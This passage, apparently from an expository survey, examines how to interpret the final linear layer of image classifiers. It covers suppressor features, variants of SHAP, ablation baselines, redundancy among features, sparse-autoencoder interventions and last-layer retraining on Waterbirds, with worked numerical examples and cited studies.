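Both sides are right about the duck classifier, which relies on the feature $h_2$ but not on brightness, the property that $h_2$ responds to. An explanation that lists $h_2$ describes the layer correctly, but it misleads a reader who takes it to mean that the classifier goes by brightness. An explanation that omits $h_2$ can also mislead, because an engineer who deleted the feature as unimportant would lose a third of the correct answers. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to prune a model needs to know every feature it uses, and that one explanation can't serve every purpose.

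Martin and Haufe point out that association with the label is also too narrow a test of whether a feature is informative. Two features can together determine the label even if neither is associated with it alone. For example, this happens when each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability and the label is their product.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, define separately what it means for a feature to be irrelevant under several notions of relevance. Four of their definitions, put as questions, give these answers for the duck example:

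| Question | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the output change when only this feature changes? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is this feature associated with the label by itself? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does it add information about the label to the other two? | No | No | No |
| Would the best possible classifier do worse without it? | No | No | No |

The entries in the last two rows are all "no" because the label can be worked out either from $h_3$ or from $h_1$ and $h_2$ together, and removing any one feature leaves one of these ways intact. If the network had no $h_3$, both rows would have "yes" for $h_1$ and $h_2$. The causal definition in Raskutti et al. concerns whether changing the feature changes the label itself, and changing a number inside a network cannot change whether an animal is a pigeon or a duck.

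### What explanation methods do with a suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated what popular explanation methods give for a similar problem with two features, one informative and one a suppressor, whose noise is correlated. They explained the best possible linear classifier, so the results don't come from poor training. These methods gave the suppressor non-zero importance:

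- gradients and Integrated Gradients
- LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input
- permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the damage
- partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature varies
- counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that flips the answer
- SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, in both of its common versions.

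The activation pattern gave the suppressor zero, as did a few methods that average the output over inputs sharing the same value of a feature. Wilming and his co-authors attribute these zeros to using statistics from the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, since one of the two versions of SHAP also uses the correlations in the data. Removing features and measuring accuracy, a common test of whether an explanation is faithful, can't settle which methods are right either. Removing a suppressor lowers accuracy, so the test favours the methods that mark it.

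The two versions of SHAP show how much depends on the definition. A Shapley value comes from revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the expected output. The versions differ in how they fill in the features not yet revealed. The interventional version draws them from all pictures, whereas the conditional version draws them only from pictures that match the features already revealed. For the dark duck, whose features are −1, −2 and 1, they give:

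| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |

For a linear layer, interventional values are the features' contributions, each measured from that feature's average. They show that $h_1$ counts against "duck" on this picture and that the suppressor reverses the decision. Conditional values assign most of the credit to $h_3$, which has no weight, and some to $h_2$, so they satisfy neither Janzing's criterion nor Haufe's.

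*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the dispute over which version to use. Janzing and his co-authors recommend interventional values for almost every purpose. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management, because the interventional version evaluates the model on combinations that never occur in the data, such as $h_1 = 3$ with $h_2 = -2$. This objection is serious for a deep network, which may behave erratically on such combinations, but less so for a last layer, whose weights give the exact output for any combination.

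Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional rankings depends on the application, and they tested this on two applications. In the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's features to the average one by one, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the interventional ranking. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a model that used only some of the genes. Here they found more of the 40 with the conditional ranking, because it also gave credit to genes that the model did not use but that were correlated with the ones it did. Someone who wants to know what a last layer does needs to know which features affect the model's output, as the loan applicant does,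 whereas the gene study is closer to asking which features carry information about ducks.

The activation pattern works only for linear models, so it suits a last layer but not a whole network. Gjølbye and colleagues extended it to non-linear models with PatternLocal. Like LIME, PatternLocal first fits a linear model that approximates the network around one input. It then takes training examples from the same neighbourhood and regresses their features on the linear model's output, which gives a local activation pattern.

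The toy example has two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a noise term $d$. The inputs are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, and the label depends on whether the two signals have the same sign. The best classifier uses the sign of $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. Near any input its local weights satisfy $w_1 - w_2 + w_3 = 0$, so the suppressor $x_3$ usually has a non-zero weight. But the covariance between $x_3$ and the local output is the variance of $d$ times $w_1 - w_2 + w_3$, which is zero. This calculation, however, uses covariances from the full dataset. In a very small round neighbourhood the three inputs vary almost independently, and the pattern reverts to the weights, including the weight on the suppressor, so the method needs a fairly wide neighbourhood.

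Gjølbye and co-authors also tested PatternLocal on synthetic images of block shapes over noise, where they knew which pixels mattered. It clearly beat the other methods on most of the non-linear tasks. But when the shapes moved and rotated over correlated noise, it did no better, and sometimes worse, than simple edge filters, which ignore the classifier. The method also needs training examples near each input, with the same things in the same places. Brain scans meet this condition, but the researchers warn that natural photographs may not.

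### Would a trained layer ignore $h_3$?

Training is unlikely to produce the weights (1, −1, 0) when $h_3$ gives the answer by itself. But the usual ways of training a last layer don't ensure that the features that separate the classes are the same ones the decision depends on.

Weight decay favours weights with a small sum of squares, while the lasso, a common penalty for producing sparse models, favours a small sum of absolute values. All three sets of weights below give a logit difference of exactly $y$:

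| Weights | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (1/3, −1/3, 2/3) | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The weights that do so with the smallest sum of squares are (1/3, −1/3, 2/3), so weight decay gives $h_3$ the largest weight but keeps the suppressor. With these weights, setting $h_2$ to zero no longer causes errors, and neither does setting $h_3$ to zero, although both features still affect the logit difference.

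The lasso gives the weights (0, 0, 1). This drops the suppressor, but it also drops $h_1$, which differs between ducks and pigeons, so a feature that separates the classes again goes unused. If the network had an exact copy of $h_3$, weight decay would split the weight equally between the two. The lasso penalty would be the same for every split, and a tiny difference in scale could decide which copy gets the weight. Chen and colleagues describe the same behaviour in gene data: the lasso selects a few features from each correlated group, whereas the elastic net, which combines both penalties, spreads the weight among them. A sparse final layer like the one Wong and colleagues fitted can therefore leave out features that separate the classes just as well as the ones it keeps.

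A stronger version of the objection comes from neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training* (2020). They kept training image classifiers long after the error on the training pictures had reached zero, using datasets with equally many pictures per class. The features of all training pictures in a class moved towards the class average, and the averages spread out until they were equally far apart. The last layer's weights for each class lined up with that class's average, measured from the average over all classes. With two classes, this makes each feature's weight difference proportional to the gap between its class averages, so the weights and the activation pattern point in the same direction.

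In the duck example, the gaps between the class averages are 2, 0 and 2, so aligned weights would be (1/2, 0, 1/2) and the logit difference would be $y + d/2$. This is zero for dark ducks and bright pigeons, so the classifier gives both classes the same score. Alignment works only once the earlier layers have removed brightness from $h_1$, and then there is no noise left to suppress. A network that still gets some of its training pictures wrong hasn't reached this stage.

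A fully collapsed network has collapsed only on its training pictures. If the features of every new picture also landed on the average of the correct class, the network would never misclassify a new picture. Suppose that all the training photographs had medium brightness. Then $h_1$ and $h_3$ would both equal $y$, $h_2$ would always be zero, and weight decay would lead to the weights (1/2, 0, 1/2), perfectly aligned with the class averages. On new photographs of varying brightness, $h_1$ would change with the brightness, and the layer would have no weight on $h_2$ to correct for it. If the new ducks were swimming with their feet under water, $h_3$ would no longer separate the classes but would still have a weight of 1/2.

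## What removing features shows

A last layer can ignore a feature that separates the classes, so researchers often test a feature by ablation, replacing its value with a baseline and recording what happens to the output. In the middle of a network this is a real experiment, because nobody can work out by hand how the later layers will respond. In a linear last layer it is arithmetic. Replacing feature $j$ by the baseline $b$ lowers A's lead over B by exactly

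$$(w_{A,j} - w_{B,j})(f_j - b)$$

This is the feature's contribution to the logit difference, measured from $b$.

How many decisions change depends on how far the winning class's score is above the others, so one has to count the changes on real pictures. With more than two classes, the winner must outscore all the others, so replacing a feature with equal weights for "duck" and "pigeon" can still change the decision from "duck" to "goose". Counting the changes takes little computation, because one can store the features of all the test pictures, make the replacement and compare the scores without running the earlier layers again.

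Flips have to be counted separately for groups of features, because the reductions in the lead add up, and removing several features can flip the answer even when removing any one of them doesn't. Suppose class A leads by 1.0 and three features each add 0.4 to that lead. Removing one of them leaves a lead of 0.6, and removing two leaves 0.2, so the answer stays the same. Removing all three puts A behind by 0.2, and the answer flips.

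### Choosing a baseline

In the three-feature network, A led by 0.7 on a picture where feature 1 was 2, and the weight difference for feature 1 was 0.9. Suppose that A and B are equally common, that feature 1 averages 2.0 on A and 0.5 on B with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class, and that its lowest value on any picture is −1. The result of "removing feature 1" then depends on what replaces it:

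| Baseline | Value put in | Loss of lead | New lead | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.80 | −1.10 | B |
| Mean over all pictures | 1.25 | 0.68 | 0.02 | A |
| Minimum | −1 | 2.70 | −2.00 | B |
| Value from a typical picture of B | 0.5 | 1.35 | −0.65 | B |
| Value from another typical picture of A | 2.0 | 0 | 0.70 | A |

Removing a feature usually means setting it to zero. This makes sense for an averaged feature that follows a ReLU, because zero means that the filter detected its pattern nowhere in the picture. It makes less sense for a feature that is never close to zero, such as the constant feature in the four-feature network. Setting that feature to zero changes the network's classification of a typical picture of A to B.

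The minimum also represents absence, and it is at least a value the feature has taken. But it depends on a single extreme picture, so a low percentile is more stable.

Replacing a feature's value with its mean removes only the information specific to this picture, but the mean depends on the mix of pictures. If 90% of them showed A, the mean of feature 1 would be 1.85, and replacing the value 2 with that mean would lower A's score by only 0.14.

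Resampling replaces the feature's value with its value from another picture. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) use such swaps to study language models in *Parasite Features*, copying a neuron's value from the run on one input into the run on another. In a linear layer, the average loss over many random swaps equals the loss from using the mean, but how often the answer flips can differ. In the example, the answer flips whenever the new value is below about 1.22. Assuming bell-shaped distributions, 93% of the values from B and 6% of those from A are that low, so random swaps flip the answer about half the time, while using the mean never flips it.

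The baseline matters even more when many features are replaced at once. Suppose 100 features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 and average 1.15 on ducks and 0.85 on pigeons. The layer adds them up and classifies the bird as a duck if the sum is over 100, which is right 93% of the time. Replacing 20 of the features by their mean of 1 lowers accuracy to 91%. Replacing the same 20 by zero lowers it to 59%, because the sum drops by 20 on average and most ducks fall below the threshold. Both replacements remove the same information about the bird, so the extra loss of accuracy comes only from the lower sum.

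### The dispute over class-selective units

Much of the evidence from ablation concerns units in earlier layers. A unit is a single neuron or, in a convolutional layer, one filter's map. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues removed single units and found that a unit's class selectivity index poorly predicted how much overall accuracy fell. They concluded that analysing highly selective units, or searching for the images that activate them most, might mislead people about how a network works.

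Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment and also looked at each class separately. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, then removed one unit at a time by setting its weights and bias to zero. Their most detailed results come from three convolutional layers of AlexNet, including the last, conv5. Two hidden dense layers lie between conv5 and the logits, so these units are not final-layer features, and the effect of removing one can't be worked out by simple arithmetic.

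Removing any one unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 percentage point, as Morcos and colleagues would have predicted, but accuracy on individual classes could fall far more. When a conv5 unit that responded to beds was removed, overall accuracy on Places went from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. With 365 equally common classes, these two losses lower overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

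Picking the class that loses the most accuracy out of 365 exaggerates the damage somewhat. Places has 200 test pictures per class, and if removing a unit spoiled the classification of a random 1% of pictures, the worst-affected class would typically lose 3 or 4 points by chance. Losses of 23 and 50 points are well beyond that. Zhou and colleagues also compared units with random directions, which are mixtures of all the units in a layer. Removing a random direction did less damage to the worst-affected class than removing a unit, both in conv5 and in the last block of ResNet-18.

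The two studies are compatible. In the AlexNet trained on Places, removing a more selective unit reduced overall accuracy less, but reduced accuracy more for the worst-affected class. Zhou and colleagues also used a unit's selectivity for each class to predict which class would lose the most accuracy. In networks not used to fit the predictor, it was right for 38% of units, compared with about 0.3% for picking a class at random. The prediction was still wrong for most units, and Leavitt and Morcos point out that the class a unit is selective for is not always the one that loses accuracy.

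The training method also affects the results. When Zhou and colleagues trained the network with dropout, which switched off a random half of the conv5 units at each training step, removing a single unit afterwards did much less damage to any class. The network had spread the information about each class over more units. Batch normalisation had a similar but weaker effect.

#### Training for and against selectivity

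Leavitt and Morcos objected to relying on ablation at all. Removing a unit shows what happens to a network that learned to work with that unit, but it can't show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. They therefore changed the training objective:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. The average covers the units in all convolutional layers but not the output layer. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

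Penalising selectivity raised the test accuracy of ResNet-18 by more than 2% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, average selectivity could fall to two fifths of its usual level without any loss of accuracy, and to about a twentieth with a loss of about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested. Tests also showed that the penalty had not merely moved the selectivity from single units into combinations of units.

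These results show that a network can classify well without selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. The AlexNet that lost its bed unit, for example, got worse at recognising bedrooms. A unit can also separate the classes despite having a low selectivity index. If a unit averages 10.1 on one class and 9.9 on the others, its index is 0.2/20, or 0.01. But if its standard deviation within each class is 0.02, the two averages are ten standard deviations apart, and a later layer can subtract 10 and magnify the difference. The last layer needs some difference between the classes to tell them apart, so an accurate network with an average index near zero must contain differences that barely affect the index.

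#### Removing groups of units

Single units may also be the wrong thing to remove. In the cumulative ablation study that proposed Kullback-Leibler selectivity, the results for single units matched those of Morcos and colleagues, but according to Leavitt and Morcos, the results for units removed one after another suggested that selectivity helps. Zhou and colleagues also removed groups, at each step choosing the conv5 unit whose removal did the most further damage to a chosen class. The class lost about 28 points on average after the first five removals and more than 40 after the first ten, whereas removing random units made almost no difference. Choosing units this way gives a worst case, but it shows that a small part of the layer can matter a great deal to one class.

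Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, sorted the units in each layer of four ImageNet classifiers into 16 equal groups, based on how much more active the units were on a target class than on other pictures and how active they were overall. In AlexNet they covered all seven layers before the output, the last of which holds the final-layer features. For each group, they trained a linear classifier to recognise the target class from those units alone. They also set the group to zero in the original network and counted how many places the correct class dropped in the network's ranking.

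Removing a group of units did the most damage when the units were both selective for the class and highly active. Removing the worst group in AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places among 1,000 classes. Units that were much less active on the target class than on other classes were enough to recognize it accurately, yet removing them had no effect. Hayne and colleagues take this as evidence that being able to read a class from some units does not show that the network uses them.

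That conclusion is right in general, but the zero baseline probably explains part of this particular result. If a unit is already close to zero on ducks, setting it to zero changes almost nothing, and the researchers measured the damage only on pictures of the target class. For example, a final-layer feature might be 0 on ducks and 2 on pigeons, with a weight for duck that is 0.6 lower than its weight for pigeon. The feature's value of 0 on ducks helps the classifier recognise them. Setting the feature to zero leaves every duck's score unchanged, but replacing it with its mean of 1 reduces duck's lead over pigeon by 0.6.

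### Redundancy

Suppose that ten features are copies of one signal, +1 on ducks and −1 on pigeons, and that each has a weight difference of 0.1. The logit difference is 1 on every duck. Setting one copy to its mean of zero leaves 0.9, and setting nine copies to zero leaves 0.1, so the classifier still gets every bird right. It can't tell the birds apart once the tenth copy is also set to zero. Ablating the copies one at a time, and restoring each before ablating the next, would not change any classification, even though the classifier uses no other information.

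This can happen even when the features are not copies of each other. In the example with 100 weak, independent features, replacing one by its mean lowers accuracy from 93.3% to 93.2%, a change that would be hard to detect in a real test. Replacing half of them lowers it to 86%, and replacing 80 lowers it to 75%.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, measured how much of this there is in real final-layer features. They took networks trained on ImageNet, kept a random subset of the features and trained a new linear layer on that subset for a different task. With a random 20% of ResNet-50's 2,048 features, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was within 5% of what the full set gave. They also looked for the smallest share of features that kept at least 90% of the full set's accuracy:

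| Task | Number of classes | Share of ResNet-50's features needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 10% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 37 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 50% |
| Flowers | 102 | 80% |

Different random subsets of the same size did about equally well, so the information isn't concentrated in a few features. Above about 20% of the layer, a random subset also did nearly as well as the same number of principal components. The layer's width seems to make this possible. Nanda and colleagues found that a version of ResNet-50 with only eight final-layer features needed over 90% of them to come close to full accuracy.

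Because each subset got a newly trained layer, these figures measure how much information remains after most features are removed. They don't measure how well the original layer would do with its old weights, which might be much worse. As the subsets shrank, the loss in accuracy fell mostly on a few classes, much as it fell on "youth hostel" when AlexNet lost one unit.

Redundancy on this scale makes a null result for one feature hard to interpret. The layer may give the feature no weight, or it may use the feature while others carry enough of the same information to keep the answer right. The leads may also be too large for the loss of one feature to overturn, or the baseline may be too close to the feature's usual value. In a last layer, one can at least recognise the first case by reading the weights. If the weight difference is not zero, the layer uses the feature, and a count of zero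 flips shows only that the rest of the sum was enough without it. Testing whether the decision depends on the information in the feature requires removing the whole group of features that carry it.

### Removing patterns instead of single features

Removing features as a group requires some principle for choosing them. Recent studies often use a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a network's activations from a few learned patterns at a time. Each pattern, usually called a sparse feature, is a direction that can involve many of the network's own features, so removing the pattern changes all of those features together.

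*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applied this to a classifier that identifies 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The last feature maps before averaging have 49 positions with 768 numbers each, and the autoencoder described each position using a dictionary of 8,192 sparse features. Sharma picked eight features that seemed to match something recognisable, such as landing gear, cabin windows or the struts between a biplane's wings, and tested each on the 50 image patches where it was strongest.

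Setting a sparse feature to zero at all 49 positions changed none of the predicted classes. On average, the correct class's logit fell by 0.098 and its lead over the best rival by 0.113. The largest effect came from removing a feature that responded to the wings and engines of the Boeing 747, which reduced the correct class's lead by 0.352. Suppressing a random sparse feature did almost nothing. Sharma measured all these changes against a run in which the autoencoder rebuilt the activations with no feature removed, so they don't include errors in the rebuilding.

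Blurring the picture itself had a much larger effect. Sharma blurred the patch where the sparse feature was strongest, together with its neighbours (a block of up to 3 × 3 patches). The lead fell by 4.9 on average, and 22.0% of predictions flipped. Blurring a random block of the same size flipped 4.5%.

The large gap between the two tests is partly expected. Since 78% of the predictions survived an average loss of 4.9, most leads must have been many times larger than 0.113, so a loss that small was unlikely to change a prediction. Blurring a block also affects every sparse feature that responds to anything in it, not only the one under study. The results fit a classifier that adds up many small pieces of evidence, which is how Sharma interprets them. They can't show that the landing gear itself matters, because the blurred block also contains nearby parts of the engine and fuselage. Eight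 hand-picked features from one network are a small sample. Sharma suggests removing groups of related sparse features next.

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) applied an autoencoder to the 512 final-layer features of a ResNet-18 that sorted pictures into ten classes. One of the resulting sparse features was active on pictures of towers, including churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but had little effect on churches, while strengthening it raised accuracy on petrol pumps. Flovik suggests that the network can also recognise churches by other patterns, such as steeples and stained glass. This is plausible, but testing it would require suppressing those patterns together with the tower feature.

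Accuracy on "chain saw", by contrast, rose slightly when the tower feature was weaker. A pattern can therefore affect a class whose pictures don't show it, by counting against that class.

Flovik's edit does not simply delete the tower pattern. It changes the last layer's weights by the rule

$$w'_{c,j} = w_{c,j} \cdot \max(0,\; 1 - \alpha\,|c_j|)$$

where $c_j$ is how strongly the pattern involves final-layer feature $j$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. Suppose that a final-layer feature has a value of 2, of which 0.5 comes from the tower pattern, and a weight of 1. Subtracting the pattern would lower the feature's contribution from 2 to 1.5. With $|c_j| = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 1$, the edit lowers it to 0.4, taking away most of what the feature owes to other patterns as well. Some of the damage to petrol pumps may come from this. The side effects on other classes were small in Flovik's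 tests, which limits the worry without removing it.

Flovik also measures how much a class relies on its main pattern by finding the $\alpha$ at which the class's logit, without the bias, reaches zero. Zero has no special meaning for a logit, since the predicted class changes when another class's logit becomes higher. In the ResNet-18, this threshold happened to agree well with the $\alpha$ at which half of a class's pictures were misclassified. In a vision transformer, the two values were further apart, and other classes' logits exceeded the correct one's earlier.

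### When an intervention creates its own effect

An intervention can fail to reveal a dependence that exists, but it can also produce an effect through a connection that the network does not normally use. Sutter and colleagues describe how this happens when searching for a direction in a network's activations that controls the output.

One thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. The experiment adds a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. Another direction lies halfway between this neuron's direction and the one that controls the verb. Copying the value along this halfway direction from a sentence about a woman into one about a man shifts the verb towards "are". The model therefore seems to choose the verb by gender, although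 by construction it doesn't.

This can also happen in the duck classifier, whose logit difference is $h_1 - h_2$. Webbed feet set $h_3$, which has no weight, and $h_2$ responds only to brightness. A pigeon of medium brightness has $h_1 = -1$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = -1$, while an equally bright duck has $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = 1$. One direction in the layer raises $h_3$ and lowers $h_2$ by equal amounts. Copying the duck's position along this direction into the pigeon moves $h_3$ from −1 to 0 and $h_2$ from 0 to −1. The logit difference rises from −1 to 0, a tie, even though the two pictures are equally bright and $h_3$ has no weight. The score changed because $h_2$ changed, by an amount that the difference in webbed feet determined.

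Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature, and they found examples in trained language models. In Llama 3.1 8B, they learned a transformation that appeared to locate the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition, because swapping values along one of its directions changed the tens digit as expected. The swap used a two-dimensional part of the activations. When they removed that part, the model still got 98.8% of the sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy at 99.12% on average. This is strong evidence but not quite proof that the model doesn't normally use that part to add, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

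They also moved inputs to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. For the carry step, inputs with and without a carry separated along one direction, but the output changed along a perpendicular direction. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does use, singular and plural inputs already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

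Ablating one final-layer feature avoids this problem, because it changes a single number and the weights determine the effect exactly. The risk arises when someone learns a direction from data. Sutter and colleagues suspect, but have not shown, that a sparse autoencoder could merge an inert direction and an influential one into a single sparse feature. A simple check in the last layer is to split the change in the logit difference into one term per feature and see whether the features that produce the effect are the ones that differed between the two pictures.

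## Fitting a new final layer on the same features

Researchers can also do the reverse of ablation, keeping the features fixed and changing the last layer's weights. They freeze every layer up to the final-layer features, so that each picture always produces the same list of numbers, and fit a new last layer to those lists using different training pictures or a different penalty on the weights. When they compare the old and new classifiers on the same test pictures, any difference in the answers must come from the last layer, because everything before it is identical.

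A network with two features shows how large the difference can be. Suppose it has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, which are equally common. The first feature responds to the bird. It averages +1 on waterbirds and −1 on landbirds, with bell-shaped noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The second feature responds to the background and is exactly +1 for water and −1 for land. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear classifier, looks for the weights that make the correct labels most probable. With enough training pictures, it arrives at these weight differences (waterbird minus landbird):

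| Training pictures where background matches bird | Weight on bird feature | Weight on background feature | Accuracy if background matches | Accuracy if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2 | 2.94 | 99% | 32% |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 84% | 84% |

The 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 95/5, the odds that the background matches the bird. Both layers receive the same two features, so the pictures on which the first feature is highest are the same for both, and they show waterbirds. Yet the first classifier gets two thirds of the birds on mismatched backgrounds wrong. On pictures like its training pictures, it does better than the second, averaging 96% against 84%, because the background helps predict the bird there.

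### Reweighting the features on Waterbirds

Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and co-authors published in 2019, turns this example into photographs. They cut birds out of CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and pasted them onto land and water scenes from the Places dataset. The classifier has to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training pictures. The matching pictures form two groups of 3,498 and 1,057, and the mismatched ones form two groups of 184 and 56. A classifier could get all 56 pictures in the smallest group wrong and lose only about 1 percentage point of average accuracy on this mix, so researchers also report accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

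Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced a method called deep feature reweighting and tested it on this dataset:

1. They took a ResNet-50 with weights from ImageNet and trained it further on all the Waterbirds training pictures, in the ordinary way.
2. They discarded its last layer and computed the final-layer features of the validation pictures, which the network had not trained on.
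3. From these they drew a balanced subset, with every picture from the smallest group and equally many random pictures from each of the other three.
4. They fitted a logistic regression on the subset, with a lasso penalty because the subset was small compared with the number of features.
5. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training set, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Both changes go in the same direction as in the two-feature example. Group DRO, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on the worst group, reached 91.4% on that group. It requires background labels for every training picture, whereas reweighting requires them only for the validation pictures. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond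 hair and only 1% of the training pictures showed blond men, reweighting raised accuracy on the worst group from 46.9% to 88.3%.

Kirichenko and her co-authors also trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and, keeping the original last layer, tested each network on birds against their usual backgrounds and against plain grey.

| Training pictures | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
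|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network was trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds, and it misclassified most of the birds in its worst group. When the background was removed, it recognised birds about as well as the other networks did. Its last layer must therefore have given some weight to information about the bird, which the background outweighed when it was present. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the logits for a Waterbirds picture are close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone, which fits this explanation.

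The last row of the table is for a network trained on grey backgrounds, which gave it no link between scenery and bird to learn. Its worst-group accuracy was still only 75.2%, about the same as for the network trained on the 95% version. Its mistakes probably come from scenery that its Waterbirds training had not prepared it for. Low accuracy on mismatched pictures is therefore not enough to show that a classifier has learned to treat water as a sign of a waterbird.

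### Information that is present and information that is used

Group DRO might make the earlier layers produce better features for recognising birds, or it might leave the features much as they were and weight them better. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) distinguished between these possibilities in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by using a balanced set of pictures to refit the last layer of networks trained with and without group DRO.

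| Training method | Worst group, original last layer | Worst group, refitted last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90.0% |

The ordinary network starts lower than the 74.9% above because it comes from a separate set of training runs. The advantage of group DRO disappears once both networks have a refitted layer. Izmailov and his co-authors repeated the comparison with other training methods and datasets, including satellite images and online comments. After refitting, none of the special methods beat ordinary training by more than 1 or 2 percentage points, which suggests that they had mostly improved the final layer's weights.

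These results show that a classifier may not use all the information in its features. The refitted layer's 91.1% shows how well a linear layer can recognise the bird from those features, but the original layer got only 68.8% from the same features. Finding bird-related features in the ordinary network is therefore not enough to conclude that it classified by the bird, and that conclusion would be wrong for many of its decisions.

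The same features can also support a different task. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) report in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* that a linear layer can predict the background well from the same features that predict the bird. With the features fixed, only the final layer's weights determine whether the classifier predicts the bird, the background or any mixture of the two.

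Refitting doesn't reveal where the information came from either. ImageNet contains many photographs of birds, so the features of a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights already carry a lot of information about them. Darbinyan and co-authors used such a network without training its features on Waterbirds. A last layer fitted on pictures with equal numbers of land and water backgrounds reached 82.9% accuracy on the worst group. Much of the information the refitted layer uses may therefore come from ImageNet training rather than from training on Waterbirds.

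Kirichenko and her co-authors got significantly better results from refitting on held-out pictures than on the training pictures. This is probably because the network already classifies its training pictures almost perfectly, including the mismatched ones. The training pictures' features have been pulled towards the correct class, so the new layer can't learn from them what goes wrong on unfamiliar pictures. The balanced set is the laborious part of the method, since somebody has to label the backgrounds. According to Kirichenko and her co-authors, a 2023 method by Qiu and others mostly avoids this labelling by giving more weight to held-out pictures on which the original network has a high loss.

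### Where refitting falls short

A new last layer can't recover information that the earlier layers have discarded. Kirichenko and her co-authors tested for this loss with Dominoes, a set of images that each have two halves. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which are very easy to tell apart. The label refers to the bottom half, which is harder to classify and shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The team trained a small network, ResNet-20, on versions in which the top half matched the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time.

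When the digit in the top half matched the label in 100% of training images, the network relied entirely on the top half and misclassified every image in its worst group. A refitted layer could still tell 7 from 9 and coats from dresses with high accuracy, but not cars from trucks. The vehicle photographs were much harder to classify than the digits, which always predicted the label in training, and the network hadn't kept enough information about the vehicles for a linear layer to use. Exceptions in 1% or 5% of the training images were enough for a refitted layer to come close to the best achievable accuracy on all three tasks.

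Dominoes also shows why blacking out part of an image is an imperfect test. To see how well the original network performed without the digit, the researchers replaced the top half of the image with black. But a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network may treat an empty half as a 1. The black half would then act as evidence for one of the classes, as setting a feature to zero can.

Refitting the last layer can also produce only part of the desired change. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture, whereas people rely on shape. When the shape and texture in a picture belonged to different classes, a ResNet-50 predicted the shape's class 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and her co-authors refitted its last layer on pictures with altered textures, which raised this share to 34.0%. Training the entire network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%.

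#### Deleting features instead of reweighting them

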